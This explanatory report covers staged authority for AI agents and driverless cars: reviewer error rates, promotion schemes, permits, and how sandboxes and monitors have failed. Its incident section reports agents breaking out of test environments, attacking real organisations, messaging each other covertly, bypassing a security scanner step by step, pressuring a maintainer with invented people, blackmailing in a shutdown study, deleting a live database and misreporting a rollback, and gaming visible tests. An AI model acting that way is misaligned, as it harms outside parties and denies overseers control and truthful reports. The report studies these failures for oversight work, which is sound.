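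The agent's own report can't replace an outside check. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the coding agent Codex reported passing its own tests in all 36 steps of one condition, but hidden tests did not always support its reports.

Even a fair test leaves a lot unproved. The repaired scoring program may pass on three temperature logs and fail on a fourth, or score schedules correctly while deleting an old file. The test may also reflect a misunderstanding of what the chemist wanted.

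An agent can also satisfy a test without doing the task. If it can read the three logs and their expected scores, it could write a program that recognises each log and returns the stored answer. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) looked for this in programs that Codex and Claude Code wrote to process recordings of Quran recitation. Both agents could see the evaluation set they were scored on. Codex's average error was less than a tenth of Claude Code's, in three runs each. The study therefore checked the programs for identifiers of individual recordings, which can be a sign of memorised answers, and found none in Claude Code's. A lower error on a visible test doesn't show which program would work better on new recordings. Developers can keep some tests hidden and replace them regularly, because an agent that receives a result after every attempt can gradually learn which answers score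 well on a hidden test.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. A reviewer misses 15% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewer therefore misses 20 × 0.15 = 3 harmful actions, catches the other 17, and raises 9,980 × 0.01, or about 100, false alarms. Only about one alarm in seven is real. A person who handles these alarms will mostly see harmless actions, which encourages the habit of approving everything.

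Now add a second reviewer of the same quality, and let either one block an action. The expected number of harmful actions that get through is

20 × 0.15 × c

where c is the probability that the second reviewer misses an action that the first has missed. If their errors are independent, c is 0.15 and the result is 0.45. If they always make the same errors, c is 1 and 3 still get through.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions let through | False alarms |
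|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3 | 100 |
| Either of two can block, independent errors | 0.45 | 199 |
| Either of two can block, identical errors | 3 | 100 |
| Both must object, independent errors | 5.55 | 1 |

The last arrangement resembles auto mode, whose second stage reviews only what the first flags. Anthropic found that adding the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on the 52 real actions from 6.6% to 17%.

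The tester study allows a rough check of whether real reviewers miss the same commands as software. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they would have missed 110, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people were more likely to miss a command if the software had missed it too. But the testers added so little mainly because they missed most commands of every kind.

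Two copies of the same model reading the same text will probably share many errors. A second reviewer is more useful if it has different evidence, such as a report of the command's effects, or works differently, as a fixed rule does.

### When should a person have the last word?

One view is that human approval is a necessary last check. Automated reviewers often misread what a user has authorised, and the user is best placed to correct them. A person may also know something that isn't in the log, such as that a colleague is using the heater, and can take responsibility for the decision. Jarmak always requires human approval for some actions, however much authority an agent gains. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

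The opposing view is that routine approval is a formality, and that developers should require approval only for a few severe actions. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. NVIDIA, which sells none of the coding agent permission systems compared here, also treats manual approval as an infrequent fallback.

The two sides disagree less about severe actions than about routine ones. The evidence strongly favours automating most routine approvals, because people catch so little when they see dozens of prompts. But asking less often may not be enough, since testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. A request to approve a severe action probably also has to show the action's likely effects and go to someone who knows the system and has time to read the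 request. Anthropic's study did not test such requests.

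## When should an agent be given standing authority at the next stage?

If people are to approve fewer routine actions, the agent needs standing authority to take them. Suppose the chemist has approved 60 heating schedules in a row without changing one. To save time, the chemist considers letting the agent run any schedule below 80 °C without asking. Whether 60 good schedules justify this depends on how often the agent can be allowed to fail, how much harm a failure would do, and how closely future schedules will resemble past ones.

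A careful organisation would limit standing authority at the next stage to one kind of task, set the criteria for granting it before looking at the agent's record, and have software withdraw it after an incident. Setting the criteria first matters because almost any long record contains a stretch that looks good.

### Promotion one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes tracking an agent's authority separately for each skill. A skill starts in an observation state, where the agent produces nothing. At level L0 the agent drafts in isolation and a supervisor reviews every output. At L1 a person approves each output before it has any outside effect, and at L2 the agent acts alone under monitoring. The chemist's agent could be at L2 for heating schedules and still at L0 for ordering reagents.

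The record for each skill consists of windows of N consecutive outputs. The correction rate ρ(W) is the share of outputs in window W that a person had to correct. Moving up from L0 or L1 requires all of the following:

- The rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
- The rate is at or below a fixed limit: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ.
- If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, a set share of the outputs reaches an acceptable score.
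- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The system automatically demotes the skill when the correction rate passes a second limit or when the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs gets too high. To regain the higher level, the agent must meet every condition again and get a new authorisation.

Read literally, the first condition requires the correction rate to fall, so it would hold back an agent that needed no corrections in either window.

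The correction rate also depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that it may be low because the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting occasional test cases. In Anthropic's tester study, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If reviewers caught mistakes at that rate, an agent that got 10% of its outputs wrong would have a correction rate of about 1.4%. Planted mistakes help to correct for this, because if a reviewer catches half of them, the agent's true error rate is probably about twice its correction rate.

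The published pilot tested a different part of the system and didn't promote or demote any agent. In each condition, one language model wrote professional advice in response to 40 to 60 prompts, and another scored it on six qualities. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system turned an expert's material into guidance. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of generating answers. The pilot had no significance tests.

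### Amazon's four tiers and a five-gear controller

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scheme built from AWS's own products and reports no test results. The scheme scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
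|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Anything, with review only afterwards |

Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score above the next tier's entry threshold for the whole window. Each tier's entry threshold is five points above its exit threshold, so that an agent near the boundary doesn't keep switching between tiers.

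Because the overall score is an average, an agent with 0 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 80 and count as "trusted". AWS therefore sets a separate floor for safety and demotes an agent immediately if its safety score falls below that floor or if the software detects injected instructions. Operators' rejections also limit the safety score, so an agent whose proposals they reject 30% of the time can't score more than 70. However, the scheme doesn't specify where the floor should be.

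The score applies to the agent as a whole, so the evidence for promotion is weaker than in the Digital Apprentice. An agent at T1 can only read and list, so the record that takes it to T2 doesn't show how well it writes. An apprentice agent at L0 has at least drafted the outputs it would later produce on its own. AWS partly compensates by having a person approve high-risk actions at T2. When one agent delegates a task to another, the lower of their tiers applies, so a restricted agent can't get around its limits by asking a trusted one.

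*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that changes an agent's authority during operation. It has five gears, including observing, suggesting, planning and executing, and certain events make the agent fall back to a safer mode. The gears control individual actions, while four broader states describe how much autonomy the system has overall. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that the system eventually settles, that failures have a fallback and that its robots don't collide.

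In 10,000 simulated episodes of an assembly cell with three robot arms, the controller detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline. The simulated fault sizes were based on measurements from the US standards institute NIST. The baseline missed nearly every anomaly, so it is easy to beat, and the detection rate alone doesn't show how often the controller would hold back a healthy robot. Fault detection is also much more useful for deciding when to reduce an agent's autonomy than for deciding when to increase it.

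| Scheme | What holds the authority | What changes it | What its developers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | Correction rate and a person's authorisation to go up; software alone to go down | Quality of outputs |
| AWS | The whole agent | Sustained score to go up, with no human sign-off described; safety floor or an attack to go down | No reported tests |
| Ramaswamy and Wang | Each agent, from moment to moment | Utility checks and fallback events | Fault detection in simulation |

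None of them has shown that the agents it promotes go on to behave well.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Sixty clean schedules therefore put an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on the failure rate. The agent may fail much less often than that, but the record can't rule out one failure in every 20 runs. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 clean runs. The estimate of three million hours for a robot's safety function used the same formula.

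A record with one failure is still useful, but the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim takes about 4,700 runs. By this measure, AWS's 50-action window is very short. An agent that fails once in 100 actions has a 61% chance of completing 50 without a failure.

The team also has to decide in advance how many runs it will count. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the team restarts the count after each failure without fixing anything, the agent has about a 40% chance of reaching 3,000 within ten attempts. A record of every attempt would show the restarts.

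### When the formula doesn't apply

The calculation assumes that future runs will be like past ones. If the agent has heated only water, 3,000 clean runs are almost no evidence of how it will handle a mixture that releases its own heat. Less obvious changes matter too, such as a larger flask or a colleague who starts sending the agent unusual requests. The chemist can limit the promotion to the conditions in the record, just as a vehicle maker states an operational design domain.

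Runs may also depend on one another. If the 3,000 runs repeat 30 schedules 100 times each, and a given schedule always gives the same result, the chemist has only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10%. Runs by 100 copies of an agent that meet the same fault on the same day aren't independent either.

A new model version is statistically a new agent, so the old version's record doesn't give a bound for it, though that record is still a reason for optimism. AWS tests every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools in a staging environment, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. This gate is sensible, but the scheme doesn't send the new version back to T1. Returning to probation after every small edit would be tedious, so organisations will be tempted to treat updates as minor.

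The hardest case is an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Its clean test runs don't show how it will behave in real use, and repeating the same tests won't change that. AWS mixes "honeypots", synthetic cases with a known correct response, into live traffic and checks which tools the agent uses and in what order. This works only if the agent can't tell the synthetic cases from real ones. Limits that hold whatever the agent does, such as a heater too weak to boil the flask quickly, work even if the agent can tell the difference.

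### A claim limited by its weakest evidence

The number of clean runs is one part of the case for promotion. The weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues combines it with the others. Each kind of evidence, or dimension, gets a grade from absent through weak and moderate to strong. If D is the claim about deployment, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument for D, and e(d) is the grade for dimension d, then the claim can have at most the grade

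L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D)

When there isn't enough public information to grade a dimension, it counts as absent.

One of the four cases involves CARLA, a driving simulator. A company has tested its driving software on simulated city streets with scripted traffic and weather, and claims that the high success rate shows the car is safe on real streets.

| Kind of evidence | Grade | Reason |
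|---|---|---|
| Control over scenarios | Strong | The testers can set and vary the conditions |
| Portability of scenarios | Strong | The simulator supports a standard way of describing them |
| Reproducibility | Moderate | Some records of software versions or scenery may be incomplete |
| Sensing and surroundings | Moderate | The simulator only approximates real sensors and streets |
| Timing | Weak | Nobody has measured the car's own hardware |
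| Transfer to the road | Weak | Nobody has compared the results with real driving |

The minimum is weak, so the claim is weak, and another million simulated miles wouldn't change that. Measuring the hardware's timing wouldn't be enough either, because transfer would still be weak. If the company improved both to moderate, the claim would rise to moderate. The company could instead claim only that the software handled the recorded scenarios in the simulator. With complete records, that narrower claim could be strong.

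The company must not leave out a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but it can change the design so that the claim no longer depends on that dimension. Suppose a separate system brakes the car whatever the driving software does. The safety argument might then depend less on how well the software detects what is around the car, and more on the brake's sensors, reaction time and ability to stop the car. Someone would have to grade those too. The brake would also need its own sensors, like the heater's thermal cut-out.

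The rule sets an upper limit on how strong a claim can be, and Singh and colleagues stress that this limit isn't a probability of safety. Strong grades everywhere wouldn't prove that the parts work together. Taking the minimum also ignores how several moderate weaknesses might add up, as does POLAR's score for recovery paths. The rule is mainly useful for deciding which test a company should do next, which often isn't the one that is cheapest to repeat.

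### California's permits for driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest record of staged promotion. Developers typically begin in simulation and on closed courses, move to public roads with a safety driver, then remove the driver, and finally charge passengers. California has issued permits for public road testing since 2014.

California approved its current autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. The Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply for commercial deployment. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. The department issues a separate permit for each step, and robotaxi companies must also meet the requirements of the state's Public Utilities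 Commission.

In California, manufacturers of autonomous vehicles must submit a safety case, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the safety case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV will evaluate its substance. For years, federal regulators had only encouraged manufacturers to publish voluntary assessments. Before issuing a deployment permit, the DMV must find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

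Seven kinds of change require a permit modification, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. Covington warns that a modification brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. This is a legal version of the principle that a record applies only to the conditions in which it was collected.

The truck developers Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test heavy self-driving trucks in California in August 2026 (Dnistran, *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*). Each truck still needs a safety driver, and it may not test on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route. *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California* (Guthrie, 2026) describes the permit as the first of three phases. The rules may not last, because the Teamsters union sued to have them repealed days before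 the permits came out (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

### What the mileage can show

Fifty thousand miles are far too few to show that a car is safe. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that the car crashes less than about once every 16,700 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles, according to figures the RAND Corporation used in 2016. A car that crashed ten times as often as a person would still have about a 39% chance of completing a 50,000-mile test phase without a crash. In the first phase, the safety driver may also have prevented some crashes. The minimum is better seen as a condition for applying, with most of the evidence for safety coming from the safety case.

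In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how many miles of test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. Crashes killed 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 mph. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the cars' safety through test driving alone before selling them.

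Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same method requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that a system matches the human rate. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. But those miles cover many software versions, and their average is weak evidence about rare situations.

### How permits have been withdrawn

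In August 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise won permission to offer paid rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet. In October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

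The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits about three weeks later. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension moved it back to an earlier stage. Cruise never resumed paid driverless rides, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

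This demotion was much slower than the schemes for software agents would require, partly because the regulator relied on the company's account of the crash. Automatic demotion works only if the system receives prompt, accurate information about the incident.

Waymo's demotion in November 2026 was narrower. The company had started freeway service in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It stopped the service in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled its fleet for a software correction in June, and returned to freeways in July. In November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

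The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway service in other states, but could still operate on surface streets. The April rules explicitly allow the DMV to impose such targeted limits, which can restrict fleet size, location, speed or the weather in which the cars drive.

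The DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo had corrected the fault once, which suggests the evidence for going back in July was too weak. To show that a corrected car mishandles fewer than one construction closure in 1,000, Waymo would need its cars to handle about 3,000 closures without an error. Freeway miles without a closure don't count. The encounters also have to be independent, so three cars entering the same closure are closer to one failure than to three.

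Waymo's other problems also involved particular situations:

- In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars after several had passed stopped school buses.
- In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, and it also recalled more than 3,000 cars over standing water.
- The June recall covered nearly 3,900 cars by CBS News's count and 3,800 by Engadget's.

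The overall figures look much better. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. Crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year, but Waymo had put more cars on the road. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* relays Waymo's own claims of 82% and 95% reductions in crashes.

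A self-driving car can be safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous to road workers. The weakest-link rule correctly accounts for this, because under it strong evidence from surface streets can't support a claim about freeways if the evidence on construction zones is weak.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has two provisions for testing systems before they reach the market, and neither sets a number of trials or a maximum failure rate.

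Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or with other states. In this legal sense, a sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with a public authority. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in 2026 reportedly extended it by a year.

The authority advises the company on risks and can suspend the testing if a significant risk can't be reduced enough. When the programme ends, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can later use as evidence that the system complies with the Act. The company remains liable for harm to others. But if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it doesn't face administrative fines for infringing the Act during the programme.

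Singh and colleagues warn against treating participation in such a programme as technical validation. An exit report that leaves out failed scenarios can mislead even if every record in it is genuine.

Article 60 covers tests in real conditions outside a sandbox. It applies to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The company must:

- submit a testing plan and get the authority's approval, although 30 days of silence counts as approval where national law allows it;
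- register the test, and limit it to six months, with one possible extension of another six;
- obtain informed consent from the people involved, with a narrow exception for law enforcement, and let them withdraw;
- have qualified people oversee the test;
- make sure that somebody can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

After a serious incident, the company has to report it and either reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test.

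The requirement that decisions be reversible is the closest to the idea of exploration. A system that ranks job applicants for a recruiter could meet this requirement. An agent that rejects applicants by email probably couldn't, because a wrongly rejected applicant might accept another job before anyone noticed the mistake.

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review, and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's original proposal would also have extended Article 60 to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Driverless cars mostly fall outside these provisions because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle safety laws.

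### What does waiting cost?

Slow promotion can do harm too. If driverless cars are safer than people, every year of delay means deaths that the cars would have prevented. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios the earlier introduction saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

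The argument depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer. RAND itself had earlier estimated that establishing such a small difference in deaths would take billions of miles, which no company could drive without deploying the cars first. It makes sense to expand in small steps, collect evidence at each one, and keep the power to reverse a step. This can limit the disruption to passengers. Under Waymo's freeway ban, for example, they lose some routes and may pay more, but they can still take a robotaxi across town.

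Rules can also move testing elsewhere without reducing the risk. Kodiak has its office in California, but Dnistran explains that Kodiak and Aurora focused on Texas while California banned heavy driverless vehicles. The people who benefit from a promotion also may not be the ones at risk. For example, a road worker in a closed freeway lane hasn't agreed to the risk created by a passenger's choice of a faster ride.

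For less serious harms, an organisation can weigh the check directly against the failures it prevents. Suppose a chemist takes 5 minutes to check a schedule, and a failed run wastes 8 hours. If the check catches every bad schedule, it saves time overall when the agent fails more than 5/480 of the time, or about 1%. About 290 clean runs would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate below that level. If the chemist catches only half of the bad schedules, the check saves less time, so the threshold rises to about 2% and 144 clean runs are enough.

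This calculation doesn't apply if a failure could injure someone, because injury can't be measured in minutes of the chemist's time. But the chemist can often reduce the loss from a failure instead of waiting for more evidence. With a smaller flask, a failed run might waste one hour instead of eight. The break-even failure rate would then be about 8%, and the 60 clean schedules would already be enough.

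## How have the boundaries between stages failed?

Gates and permits control an agent only while it stays at the stage its developers chose. In 2025 and 2026, agents repeatedly reached live systems while the people running them believed the work was under control. All the cases below involved only software. Most details come from the organisations that ran the agents, so they reflect what those organisations found and chose to publish.

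| Case | What the operators believed | What the agents reached | How it came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent would obey an instruction to change nothing | A customer's live database | The customer questioned the agent | Separate databases for development and live use |
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | The sandbox blocked outside access | A public GitHub project | OpenAI was monitoring limited internal use | A pause, then monitoring of whole sessions |
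| OpenAI's agents under test, July 2026 | The agents had no internet access and could not contact one another | OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers | A security alert, eight days after the breach of Hugging Face began | Stricter isolation and much wider monitoring |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April 2026 | The test machines were offline | Three organisations' systems | Anthropic reviewed old records | A halt to cyber evaluations, and more monitoring |
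| UK AISI's evaluation, July 2026 | Agents would use the internet only to fetch tools | Real people and an open-source project | An alert about unusual outgoing data | Internet access that staff must justify, and live monitoring |
| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | The model could not reach the internet | Limited internet access | An alert within 15 minutes | An 11-day pause, and offline training |

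Meta has also disclosed that advanced models accessed real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* names Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving AI.

### Test environments connected to the real world

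After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

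In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

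The connection was already open, so a stronger virtual machine would not have helped. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet before the tests could have exposed the problem. Part of that check is easy to automate. Before each run, a program inside the environment can try to contact an outside address, and the run starts only if the attempt fails.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting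 it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several attempts failed only because a person was vigilant.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its limits. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved when it was sound.

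### Services and credentials shared between stages

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to Lemkin, it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He said the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

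Replit's agent could delete live data during development because the same database served development and production. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would separate the two and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

OpenAI's tests in July 2026 had a similar weakness on a much larger scale. Each agent had its own sandbox, but the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents used this service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel in one week.

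The agents were supposed to solve hacking exercises. Some looked for answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data and several kinds of credentials. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Impossible tasks contributed to this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but believed the scoring program also checked how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which could not raise their scores because OpenAI's version of the program did not check this.

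OpenAI had run the tests without many of the safeguards in its released products because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. When the isolation failed, agents acted on another company's servers without those safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it.

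Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, agent activity took down the shared service, and the security team repaired it. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board, so OpenAI resumed testing, and the agents had regained internet access by 8 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause. By then Hugging Face had announced the breach without knowing who was behind it.

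### Permitted steps that added up

In other cases each action looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods and used by a limited group of employees. During one task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to recover them. A security scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then achieved the same goal through steps the scanner accepted, and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss what a series of actions would achieve together.

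The same model also posted its work to a public GitHub project. Its user had told it to report results only on Slack, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one submitted by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

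Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a more recent example, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. After a reset of its context (the text it works from), an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. A monitor that watches the whole session can flag such a script when an agent writes it, while a gate on outgoing email can act only once the script runs.

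### Should developers tell an agent its stage?

In Anthropic's three incidents, the prompt stated that nothing the models could reach was real. Early in its run, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, and reasoned that publishing the package there would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When automatic scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

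The other two models recognised that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The research model stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). That fairly describes how the models got online, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued. Anthropic also warns against concluding from three uncontrolled cases that newer models behave better.

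Telling an agent that it is being tested causes a different problem, because it may behave better than it will later. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional company where an employee planned to shut the model down and the model had learned a secret it could use for blackmail. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to first work out whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the employee in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded the situation was a test.

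The model sorted the runs itself, so they may have differed in other ways. But a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found a similar pattern. When the researchers edited a model's reasoning to remove the suspicion that it was being tested, the model covertly broke rules more often.

Developers can avoid part of this dilemma by telling the agent what it may touch instead of whether its surroundings are real. An instruction such as "attack only these three machines, and stop if you reach any other" is correct both in a simulation and on a live network, and reveals little about which one the agent is in. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. AISI had not explicitly ruled out contacting real people either.

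A model can still ignore this kind of instruction, as OpenAI's long-running model did with the one about Slack. The network therefore has to enforce the same list of machines.

### How often does isolation hold?

None of these cases gives a failure rate. Claude broke into an organisation's systems in six of the 141,006 Anthropic runs in which it could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. That ratio doesn't measure how often an environment was wrongly connected, or how often a model went online and did no damage.

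AISI's ten runs are about 8% of the 122, but that rate measures how agents behaved when they were allowed to use the internet. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21% for that model. Even this rate is hard to interpret, because the runs weren't independent. Agents in later runs found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. AISI's sandbox held in all 122 runs, which by the 3/n rule would put the escape rate below 2.5%, but the runs hardly tested the sandbox because no agent tried to break out.

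The 1,200 OpenAI agents used one shared service, so they count as closer to one failure than to 1,200. The company has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Estimating the failure rate would also require the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, and an allowance for failures that nobody has noticed. Anthropic, for example, found its earliest cases only because it looked for them, about three months after they happened.

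### Monitoring whole sequences

OpenAI paused access to its long-running model and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. If the monitor detects the model getting around a limit, it can pause the session and ask the user to review it. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, because models tended to lose track of them as sessions went on.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI gives no counts, and a model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. After several weeks of restored access, OpenAI reported no serious cases of the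 model getting round the safeguards.

In July 2026, OpenAI already used similar monitors on many training runs, but not on the evaluations that went wrong. It now monitors all its frontier training runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers of monitoring. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the complete record before alerting a person. When OpenAI replayed the July records, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

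The replay makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make its monitors better at detecting that kind of behaviour. The September incident was a better test, since nobody had arranged it. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

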